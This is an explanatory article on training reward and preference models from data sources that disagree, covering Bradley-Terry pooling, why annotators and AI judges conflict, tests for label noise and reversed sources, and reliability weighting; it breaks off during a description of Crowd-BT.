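# Training reward and preference models on data sources that disagree

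## How reward models are fitted, and what disagreement between sources does to them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use these numbers as the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for turning a raw language model into an assistant. Most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write the ideal one, so the network learns from comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the preferred one. The method is the same in robotics and simulated control, except that the two responses are trajectories (recorded stretches of behaviour).

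Comparisons rarely come from a single source. Developers combine labels from hired annotators, votes from users of public platforms, datasets from older projects, and verdicts from AI judges, which are language models prompted to pick the better answer. These sources often contradict one another, so developers must decide how much to trust each one, usually without knowing the correct label for any of the comparisons.

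### From comparisons to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

The standard link between rewards and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$ and sets

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 means an even split, 0.62 means that 65% prefer the first response, and 1.39 means that 80% do. Fitting the model means choosing the network's parameters so that the observed labels become as probable as possible, or equivalently minimising

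$$L = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the label names as better and $y_l$ is the other one. Only differences matter here: adding the same constant to every response to a prompt changes nothing. If every comparison counts equally, wherever it came from, the result is a pooled fit. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out what this takes for granted, namely that all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism.

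The reward model then trains the policy, the language model that will talk to users. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same model before this stage. The developer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

in which the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective has a simple form: $\pi(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Dividing by $\beta$ can amplify a reward a great deal. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 0.62 multiplies the odds of one response over the other by nearly 500, so a 65% lean in the labels can turn into near-certainty in the behaviour.

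Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula above for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the margin becomes

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right].$$

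DPO training minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$ over the comparisons, so it is the Bradley-Terry fit with the policy in place of a separate reward model. It also assumes a single preference mechanism, and it fits the policy directly to the average of any conflicting labels.

In both losses, the gradient from each comparison carries the factor $\sigma(-m)$, which is largest when the current margin $m$ contradicts the label. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting useful because a naive version of DPO without it could make the language model degenerate. But if a model has learned the right ranking, a reversed label, which names the worse response as the better one, contradicts the model and so gets more weight than the correct labels.

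### Where the comparisons come from

A single training run can mix very different kinds of preference data. *RightDiff* (2026) pools about 109,000 pairs from four public preference sources. One of them, Skywork Reward Preference 80K, is itself a filtered compilation of other datasets. Another, HelpSteer3, contains professional annotators' preferences and their written reasons. The makers of a third, Code-Preference-Pairs, put bugs into working programs and counted the intact version as the better response, so its labels don't record anyone's preference.

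Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used 155,577 comparisons by users of the model-comparison platform Arena and 10,000 more that Arena had flagged as bot-made or adversarial. They also had the language model Gemini 3 Flash label the users' pairs. They trained one reward model on 45,000 human comparisons, one on 110,000 Gemini-labelled comparisons and one on both together. With all comparisons weighted equally, the model trained on human data alone had the lowest loss on held-out data, even though the combined set was more than three times as large.

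Sources can differ even when they judge identical items. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a test on 209 pairs that annotators marked as better, same or worse. Trained in-house annotators matched an AI judge's labels 64% of the time, while annotators hired from the general public matched them 44% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found about 63% agreement between their researchers and their crowdworkers, compared with 50% expected by chance. They still gave equal weight to every comparison they kept.

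### Four reasons for disagreement

A low agreement rate does not show why two sources disagree, and the repair for one kind of disagreement can do damage in another.

The most familiar kind of disagreement is random error. Annotators get tired, misread and click carelessly, and their mistakes don't consistently favor either response. Suppose that 80% of careful people prefer X to Y and that a source flips one label in five at random. The share for X falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, and the margin drops from 1.39 to 0.75. The ranking stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, so it makes sense to give the noisy source less weight and let cleaner labels determine the size of the margin.

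Careless annotators may skew ratings in one direction as well as add noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that, on a 100-point harm scale, the more consistent half of annotators rated content 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Down-weighting careless annotators can therefore change which answer wins, as well as reduce noise.

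A source can also be systematically reversed. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers on the helpfulness task to choose the better response, and crowdworkers on the red-teaming task, who were trying to provoke bad behaviour, to choose the more harmful one. "Chosen" therefore means more harmful in the raw red-teaming data, and anyone who merged the two datasets without noticing would reverse every red-teaming label. A source that is wrong 80% of the time holds as much information as one that is right 80% of the time, provided someone knows to invert it, so Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, object to filtering such sources out. Their method multiplies the margin by a coefficient for each source, which can become negative. They have to assume that reliable sources outnumber reversed ones, because flipping the sign of the reward and of every coefficient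 leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged.

People also disagree because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual labels in two datasets that had several annotators per pair. Annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even when pairs with only ties or slight preferences were set aside. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Verbosity figured in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while factual and similar errors figured in 14% and 24%. These shares are somewhat uncertain because the researchers classified small samples themselves and agreed only moderately on the causes (a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6). Still, verbosity was nearly twice as common as errors in HelpSteer2 and almost three times as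 common in MultiPref.

When a minority's tastes differ, it makes sense to model the groups, or the criteria, separately, because down-weighting the minority would silence it and inverting its labels would be absurd. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives some support for separating criteria. Agreement among crowdworkers was 61.65% when they gave one overall judgment, and rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *PrefMoE* that a single reward model has to average incompatible signals, and they train several instead.

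Opposed criteria do not always need separate models. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness scored much worse than chance on the other, but a model trained on both learned to favour help in most conversations and polite refusal of harmful requests. The model could distinguish the two situations from the prompt, so one function of prompt and response could fit both sets of labels. A model averages the sources' judgements when they give opposite labels to inputs it cannot distinguish.

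The remaining reason is a difference of domain. A source may be accurate in its own domain and still be a poor guide to the target domain. Driss and colleagues trained a reward model on all 155,577 human comparisons from Arena and tested it on mathematics, science and coding. Its loss was 0.6631, against 0.693 for a model that scores every response alike, so it had learned very little about technical answers from general chat preferences. Re-weighting the same comparisons towards the technical target lowered the loss to 0.5572. Some of that gain may come from suppressing noise, since the learned weights can do that as well as correct for domain, but its size suggests that the original comparisons already contained much of the useful information.

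Real sources disagree for a mix of these reasons. AI judges, for example, are known to depart from human judgment by preferring responses in one position in the pair, longer or more fluent text, and output from their own model family (*PromptOps*, 2026). Position bias acts like random error if the developer shuffles the order of responses and like a directed error otherwise. Self-preference distorts only comparisons that include output from the judge's own model family, so a single weight for the whole source can't correct it.

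### A worked example of pooling

Suppose a reward model gives one score to each of two answer styles, X (detailed) and Y (brief). Source A contributes 900 comparisons and prefers X in 80% of them. Source B contributes 300 and prefers Y in 80%. In the pooled data, 720 + 60 = 780 of the 1,200 labels favor X, or 65%. The Bradley-Terry fit reproduces that share, so X's estimated margin over Y is $\log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62$. The standard error is $1/\sqrt{1200 \times 0.65 \times 0.35} = 0.06$, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.74.

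Source A implies a margin of +1.39 and source B a margin of −1.39. The interval lies a long way from both. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would narrow it to between 0.58 and 0.66, so collecting more makes the fit surer of a value that neither source holds. If the batch sizes were swapped, with 900 comparisons from B and 300 from A, the margin would be −0.62: the size of each batch, often an accident of budget, decides which style the policy learns to produce. (What the 65% does measure, when the two groups simply want different things, is a question for the discussion of separate reward functions.)

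A developer cannot detect the problem from the output. The likelihood depends on the labels only through the total of 780, and a single source with a mild preference for X could have produced the same total. The training loss settles at 0.65 per comparison, which is ordinary for a closely contested pair. Fitting A and B separately would lower the loss to 0.50, but a developer who has discarded the source names cannot do this. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in trained reward models. Even when every individual label was used in training, the models predicted similar reward gaps between responses on pairs that divided annotators and pairs where they agreed.

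The right margin depends on why B disagrees, and the same 1,200 labels give very different answers:

| What is true of source B | Response | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special (pooled fit) | Weight all comparisons equally | 0.62 | 0.50 to 0.74 |
| Its labels are worthless | Give B zero weight | 1.39 | 1.22 to 1.55 |
| Its labels are reversed | Invert B and pool | 1.39 | 1.24 to 1.53 |
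| Its annotators have other tastes | Fit A and B separately | 1.39 for A, −1.39 for B | 1.22 to 1.55; −1.67 to −1.10 |
| It alone comes from the target domain | Give A zero weight | −1.39 | −1.67 to −1.10 |

The counts are evidence against one row. Random labels would split about evenly, and 240 out of 300 is far from even, so B is not just noise. Choosing among the other rows requires information beyond the two totals, and tests exist for some of these distinctions.

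The narrowing interval is an instance of a general result. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that when no setting of a model matches the process that produced the data, the estimate concentrates around the setting closest to that process in Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the example, that setting is 65%. The stated confidence level can also be wrong. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), a nominal 95% interval from a wrong model may contain the true value at a rate arbitrarily far from 95%, even when the model can still identify the quantity of interest.

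### Priors, and what multiplying likelihoods assumes

Another way to combine sources is to add them one at a time using Bayesian statistics. The prior is the probability distribution over the unknown quantity, here the margin, before the new data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the new data given each possible margin. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives the updated distribution, called the posterior.

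If source A's result is used as the prior, centred on 1.39 with a standard deviation of 0.08, it predicts that about 60 of B's 300 labels will favour Y, give or take 8, but 240 do. This is called prior-data conflict, which means that the new data would be very improbable if the prior, built from earlier information, were right. *A limit result for the prior predictive* describes conflict as arising where the likelihood is relatively high and the prior relatively low. Bayes' rule still gives a posterior despite the conflict. If the prior is exactly A's likelihood, the posterior matches the pooled result, with the same peak at 0.62 and the same width.

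Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, distinguish prior-data conflict from a failure of the sampling model, the part of the analysis that describes how the data arise. Enough new data can overcome a bad prior, but the only way to fix a bad sampling model is to change it. Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, make the same distinction. With a wrong likelihood, no parameter value fits the data well, whereas in a prior-data conflict some value fits well but had very little probability under the prior.

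With preference data, the diagnosis depends on whether the analyst treats the older source, A, as a prior or as data. If A is the prior, a margin of −1.39 fits B's labels perfectly, and the problem looks like prior-data conflict. If A and B are both data, no single margin fits both, and the sampling model is wrong. When A is the prior, collecting more and more data from B moves the margin to −1.39, which solves the problem only if B was the right source to trust. Discounted priors, which reduce A's influence sooner when B contradicts it, also help only if B was the right source to trust.

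Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, spell out the assumption behind the multiplication. For evidence $\tilde\theta^1$ and $\tilde\theta^2$ about a true reward $\theta^*$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta^* \mid \tilde\theta^1, \tilde\theta^2) \propto p(\theta^*)\, p(\tilde\theta^1 \mid \theta^*)\, p(\tilde\theta^2 \mid \theta^*).$$

Multiplying the likelihoods requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent given the true reward, and each likelihood to describe correctly how its source produces evidence from that reward. In the paper's example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Inference from her words gives high confidence in toast, while inference from her choices gives high confidence in cake, so at least one is wrong. Every candidate reward then has a tiny likelihood under one of the two sources.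 The product is therefore low everywhere, and the posterior obtained by rescaling it may be worthless.

A compromise between the sources need not be safe either. In another example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice can fly for $1 in nine hours, $2 in five, $6 in two or $9 in one. She asks for the shortest flight, which they encode as a weight of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, but her past bookings suggest −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The $9 flight scores highest under the first reward and the $1 flight under the second. They want the assistant to stay uncertain across the whole range between the two rewards and ask her. Averaging the rewards would instead book the five-hour flight for $2, which is not the best option under either one.

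## Finding out whether sources conflict, and why

The cheapest evidence about why sources disagree comes from comparisons that two of them have both labelled. If there are none, the developer can test a model trained on one source against the labels of another. If the annotators are still available, the developer can also put some questions to them twice. (For an older source that now serves as a prior, a prior-predictive check does similar work.)

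### Agreement on shared comparisons

Two people who click at random still agree on half of all two-way choices, so the raw agreement rate needs a correction. Cohen's kappa supplies it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each source kept its overall mix of answers but chose independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Bai and colleagues found 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.26. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, handles graded scales and annotators who labelled only partly overlapping sets of items. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses it for both reasons.

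Kappa misleads when nearly all the answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 99.5% of 200 judgments, but their kappa was 0.000. That happens if one annotator gives the same answer 200 times and the other differs once, because the agreement expected by chance is then also 99.5%. Reporting both raw agreement and kappa is safer, as is shuffling the order of the responses so that annotators choose "first" and "second" about equally often.

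Agreement between annotators is low in real preference datasets. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each), where the weighting penalises disagreements more the further apart the two answers are. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. The public release of HelpSteer2 had only about 10,000 pairs because its creators had removed those with high disagreement, so measuring agreement on that release gives too high a figure. Measuring agreement also requires individual labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lists four public datasets with several annotations per comparison: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM.

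The rate at which two sources agree does not show which of them is wrong. If they report the true preference with reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$ and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability $r_1r_2 + (1-r_1)(1-r_2)$. An agreement rate of 63% is equally consistent with two sources that are each right about 75% of the time and with one perfect source paired with one that is right 63% of the time.

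The independence assumption is doubtful for AI judges. On 300 samples in *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, and AI judges did so more than 90% of the time. The gap is probably real, since sampling error is only about ±4.5 points, but it could mean either that the judges are more accurate than people or that they share the same biases. Agreement among humans helps narrow down the cause. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so human noise is unlikely to explain large gaps between their ratings and those of the study's two AI judges.

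### Training on one source and testing on another

Sources often have no comparisons in common. In that case, the developer can train one reward model per source, test each model on held-out comparisons from every source, and compare their accuracy, which is the share of pairs that a model ranks the same way as the label. Raw scores aren't useful here because randomly flipped labels shrink the differences between them.

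To see how to read the result, suppose source A reports the true preference 90% of the time, source B 70% and source C 20%. Source D is also right 90% of the time, but it covers another domain, where training on the other sources helps little. Each model has enough data to learn which response its source usually prefers.

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Tested on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
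| A | 90% | 70% | 20% | 55% |
| B | 90% | 70% | 20% | 55% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 80% | 45% |
| D | 55% | 53% | 46% | 90% |

A model trained on B does well, even though models score poorly when tested on B. B's labeling errors are random, so training averages them out, but they still limit the accuracy that any model can reach on B's own labels. A model trained on C predicts C's labels well and the other sources' labels far worse than chance, which is the pattern that reversed labels produce. A model trained on D predicts almost nothing beyond D's own labels. The pattern is less clear with real data, because a small or noisy source also trains a weaker model. Cutting every source to the same number of comparisons removes the effect of size.

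The table cannot distinguish reversed labels from opposite tastes, because annotators who sincerely wanted the opposite of what A's annotators want would produce the same row and column as C. A figure below 50% also doesn't prove that one model can't fit both sources, and Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data are a counterexample. Adding a row for a model trained on the pooled data helps to check this. If that model is as accurate on each source as a model trained on that source alone, the sources disagree only on inputs that the model can tell apart.

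A variant that takes fewer resources scores every dataset with one outside reward model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied this to public DPO datasets and found a noticeable share of pairs in which the rejected response scored higher, including pairs from HelpSteer and from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. The paper treats these pairs as potentially mislabelled, but the outside model may be wrong instead. The outside model may also be less independent than it looks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, shared a base model or had very similar training data.

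### Asking the same person twice

People can disagree with each other because of error or taste, but when one person answers the same comparison differently on two occasions, the change is harder to attribute to taste. The usual test is to have people repeat some comparisons after a delay, with the two responses in the opposite order. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response 68.0% of the time. The sample is small, and the 95% interval is about 57% to 79%. If mistakes on the two occasions are independent, 68% agreement means that each label matches the person's settled preference 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The unstable choices were those that participants had marked "slightly better", and the study tested its models only on choices marked "much better".

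If the interface shuffles the order of the responses, researchers can check for position bias without repeating any comparisons. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), 32 annotators chose the left-hand response in 50.8% of their non-tied judgments, with a standard deviation between annotators of 5.3 points. With about 49 comparisons each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points, so there is no sign that some annotators favored the left-hand response and others the right-hand one.

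Two datasets may also conflict because one contains ratings and the other contains comparisons, even if the same people produced both. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) checked ratings of single responses against direct comparisons of the same responses, and found that the two often contradicted each other for both human and AI annotators. For GPT-3.5 at one setting, 56% of the cases were inconsistent.

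Most existing datasets contain no planned repeats. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, therefore searched for similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, 136 of 683 such pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. One annotator had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, whose annotators rate how harmful prompts are, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because more than half of the 673 involved prompts that differed in meaning and deserved different ratings. Among the 281 observations on equivalent prompts, 29.2% differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. Those 281 observations come from three pairs of prompts, so the rate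 could be quite different for other material.

Annotators can also be tested for consistency without repeating questions. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes looking for circular preferences, where an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The signal is weak because only two of the eight possible sets of answers to three such questions are circular, so someone answering at random passes three times in four. A careful annotator can also fail by judging two of the pairs on grammar and the third on fluency. The test also can't detect an annotator who reverses every label.

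### Monitoring attention

Questions with known answers catch annotators who aren't reading. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses, and 46 of the 48 judgments on them gave the top similarity score. Someone clicking at random passes a two-way question half the time, but has only a 3% chance of passing five in a row. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of its 972 judgments for failed attention checks, incomplete response pairs and other irregularities. Passing is weak evidence of quality, though. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and did well on unambiguous items.

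A company can also have experts re-label part of each annotator's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how many comparisons this takes. In their model an annotator judges carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin, and agrees with the expert with probability

$$\frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad \bar c = \mathbb{E}\big[4(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)\big],$$

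where $p$ and $p_e$ are the probabilities that a careful annotator and the expert prefer the first response. When most comparisons are close calls, $\bar c$ is near zero and the expert's labels reveal very little. On three of the four datasets they examined, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 inspected comparisons per annotator.

They propose showing annotators some comparisons twice instead. The two answers match with probability $\frac12 + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$, where $\delta$ measures how inconsistent even a careful annotator is. If careful annotators and the expert each choose the more popular response 80% of the time, $\bar c$ is 0.36. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert on 68% of comparisons, and one who is careful only 80% of the time agrees on 64.4%. Telling them apart takes about 1,100 expert checks, if the company accepts a 5% risk of passing the careless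 annotator and a 20% risk of failing the careful one. With $\delta$ at 0.1, the careful annotator gives the same answer to a repeated question 95% of the time and the careless one 86%, so about 70 repeats are enough.

The saving depends on careful people answering consistently. If the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were all fully careful, their 68% repeat rate implies a $\delta$ of 0.64, and repeated questions need the same 1,100 or so. Repeated questions also don't detect people who consistently apply a bad rule, such as always choosing the longer answer, or deliberate poisoners who answer consistently.

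Chatbot users write their own prompts, so the platform can't insert known-answer questions or ask for repeats. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest drawing the two responses from models of unequal strength. If the stronger model wins a share $\mu$ of careful comparisons, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks its response with probability $\frac12 + \eta(\mu - \frac12)$. A user who picks it about half the time is probably clicking at random. The choices alone don't determine both quantities, because a fully attentive user with $\mu$ at 0.6 and a user with $\eta$ at 0.2 and $\mu$ at 1 would both pick the stronger model's response 60% of the time. Cai and Li therefore assume that $\mu$ is the same for every user and known from a few dozen expert labels.

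The method was tested on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to simulate an attentive user. Keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised a DPO-trained model's win rate over its starting point by 1 to 6 points. When the two response models were equally strong, this filtering left the win rate at 59%, whereas filtering on the users' true attentiveness raised it to 67%. Every simulated user had the same tastes, so the experiment could not show that the filter would wrongly remove a real user who looks inattentive because he prefers the weaker model's short answers.

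### Telling error from a difference of values

If annotators disagree because of error, they should contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another. If they disagree because they want different things, each should be fairly consistent while the group is divided. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that annotator $j$ prefers the first response in comparison $i$. Let $W$ be the rate at which people agree with themselves on a repeat, and $B$ the rate at which two different people agree. When repeated answers are independent given $p_{ij}$,

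$$W - B = 2\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_j(p_{ij})\big],$$

so the gap measures how much stable preferences vary between people.

Suppose two annotators chosen at random agree only 50% of the time. If everyone is choosing at random, $W$, the rate at which annotators repeat their own answers, is also 50%. If half of them choose X nine times in ten and the other half choose Y nine times in ten, $W$ is 82%. Only repeated questions can distinguish the two cases, because agreement between annotators is the same in both. Agreement between annotators and $W$ must be measured on the same people and the same items. Subtracting Bai and colleagues' 63% from the 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would be meaningless because the tasks were different. The delay before a question is repeated also matters, because people who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are.

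The method fails when an annotator makes the same error consistently. Someone who misread the instructions, or who always rewards confident wording, agrees with himself but not with others, as would someone with different values, so repetition can't distinguish the two. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. They recommend interviewing annotators, or testing statistically whether particular items work differently for different groups.

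Giving annotators more information can also help. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had the same annotators filter three similar sets of preference data, with more support each time. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their filtering raised a reward model's score by 0.4 points from 71.0. Giving them notes on the task and on what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points, and a full protocol with search engines and other tools raised it to 3.2. A label that changes once the annotator has looked up the facts was probably an error, because looking up facts shouldn't change a preference such as one for short answers.

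The opposite mistake is to treat a weak preference as an error. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given identical content clearly different scores. They classed 25 as reflecting no real preference and 14 as preferences that the person made up on the spot. One of those 14 involved a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same annotator scored at 87 and 54. A person could reasonably find such an answer either balanced or evasive, so the scores still carry some information. The classes depend on the researchers' reading of the content. Because they looked only at inconsistent cases, the counts don't measure how common either kind of rating is overall.

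Filtering out inconsistent annotators carries a similar risk. The 13-point difference in mean harm ratings given in the abstract of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. Filtering also flips 18.6% of majority verdicts, but the new verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent, so selecting for consistency may favour people who use the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

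### How much untreated noise costs

In the most widely repeated estimate, from a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler, a 10-percentage-point increase in label noise could lower the win rate by 30 points. More recent experiments with DPO mostly show much smaller drops. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) flipped labels uniformly at random and averaged over ten runs. *CompassDPO* (2026) did the same with safety data on a small model, Pythia-2.8B, and also counted unsafe responses with two automatic classifiers. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) includes a test in which the chance of a flip depends on the comparison.

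| Work | Dataset and type of flip | Share flipped | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Symmetric Losses* | Anthropic HH, uniform | 0% to 40% | Win rate | 84.5% to 79.6% |
| *On Symmetric Losses* | UltraFeedback, uniform | 0% to 40% | Win rate | 60.3% to 55.5% |
| *CompassDPO* | PKU-SafeRLHF, uniform | 0% to 30% | Win rate | 44.2% to 41.8% |
| *CompassDPO* | PKU-SafeRLHF, uniform | 0% to 30% | Unsafe, first classifier | 57% to 69% |
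| *CompassDPO* | PKU-SafeRLHF, uniform | 0% to 30% | Unsafe, second classifier | 19% to 25% |
| *Unbiased Alignment* | Depends on the comparison | 20% to 40% (average) | Win rate | 68.7% to 56.4% |

Every 10 points of uniform flips lowered the win rate by roughly one point, while flips that depended on the comparison lowered it by about six. The difference makes sense because the model learns the wrong ranking when more than half the labels for a comparison are flipped. A uniform rate of 40% stays below that threshold, but a rate that varies between comparisons and averages 40% can exceed it on the hard ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also used flips that depended on the comparison, and found that DPO and a related method, SimPO, were the most sensitive of the methods it tested. Real annotators probably err more on hard comparisons, so the uniform experiments likely understate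 the damage.

These experiments add noise to labels that already contain some, so 0% means no extra flips. The apparent effect of noise also depends on the measure. In *CompassDPO*, win rate fell by 2.4 points while unsafe responses rose by 12 points, by one classifier's count. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), one DPO variant's accuracy on test comparisons rose slightly as noise increased, which would have made the noise look harmless if the win rate of its responses, which fell, had not also been measured.

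### When another source makes the model worse

Merging public datasets can waste most of the added data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, and in one test added 12 million of them without curation. The resulting reward model did no better than one trained on a small, carefully chosen seed set, whereas curated additions kept improving it. Reversing the labels of pairs that had failed curation and putting them back helped further. Random labels would have been just as useless after reversal, so at least part of the rejected pool must have pointed the wrong way by the standards of the benchmarks. (Finding out which single labels are reversed is a harder problem.)

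An added source can also do harm, as the AI labels did in Driss and colleagues' equally weighted mix. The harm may depend on the model as well as the source. *CoMerge* (2026) added small amounts of a second or a third preference set to a first. The second set lowered Llama-3.2-3B's average score from 0.971 to 0.962 but raised Gemma-2-2b's from 0.934 to 0.936. The third set helped Llama and hurt Gemma by similar amounts. Changes this small may partly be chance, but they are a reason to test a new source on the model that will use it.

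Mixing data sometimes helps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that training on the preference data from every round beat training on a sample of it or on the newest round alone. But those rounds were part of one training process, so there was less reason to expect their data to conflict. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) held the total at 10,000 comparisons and found that an even split between counselling and general data gave the best average accuracy across a counselling test and a general one. That average favours a model trained on both kinds of data, so a developer who cared only about counselling would need to look at the counselling score alone.

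## Weighting each source by its estimated reliability

If each comparison records its source, the training procedure can estimate how reliable each source is and weight its labels accordingly, so a developer doesn't have to either drop a doubtful source or count it in full. The difficulty is circular, because estimating reliability requires knowing the correct labels, and working those out requires knowing which sources to believe.

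Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this for patient records, estimating each observer's error rates even though the patients' true answers were unavailable. It helps to see why this is possible at all. Rearranging the earlier formula for the agreement rate $a_{12}$ of two sources with reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$ gives

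$$2a_{12}-1=(2r_1-1)(2r_2-1).$$

That is one equation with two unknowns, but adding a third source that labels the same items gives three equations with three unknowns. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Then $(2r_A-1)^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so A's reliability is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C.

However, reliabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates. The analyst can't tell three good sources from three reversed ones from the labels alone, and so has to assume that the sources are mostly good. The calculation also goes wrong if the sources make the same mistakes. The methods for reward models have both weaknesses too.

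### Two ways to put reliability into the Bradley-Terry model

Most preference datasets don't have three labels for each comparison. A shared reward model makes up for this, because the fit can check one source's labels against scores learned from everyone else's comparisons. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, did this for ranked lists of items with a method called Crowd-BT. If $m$ is the margin of the first response over the second, a source with reliability $q$ prefers the first with probability

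$$q\,\sigma(m) + (1-q)\,\sigma(-m).$$

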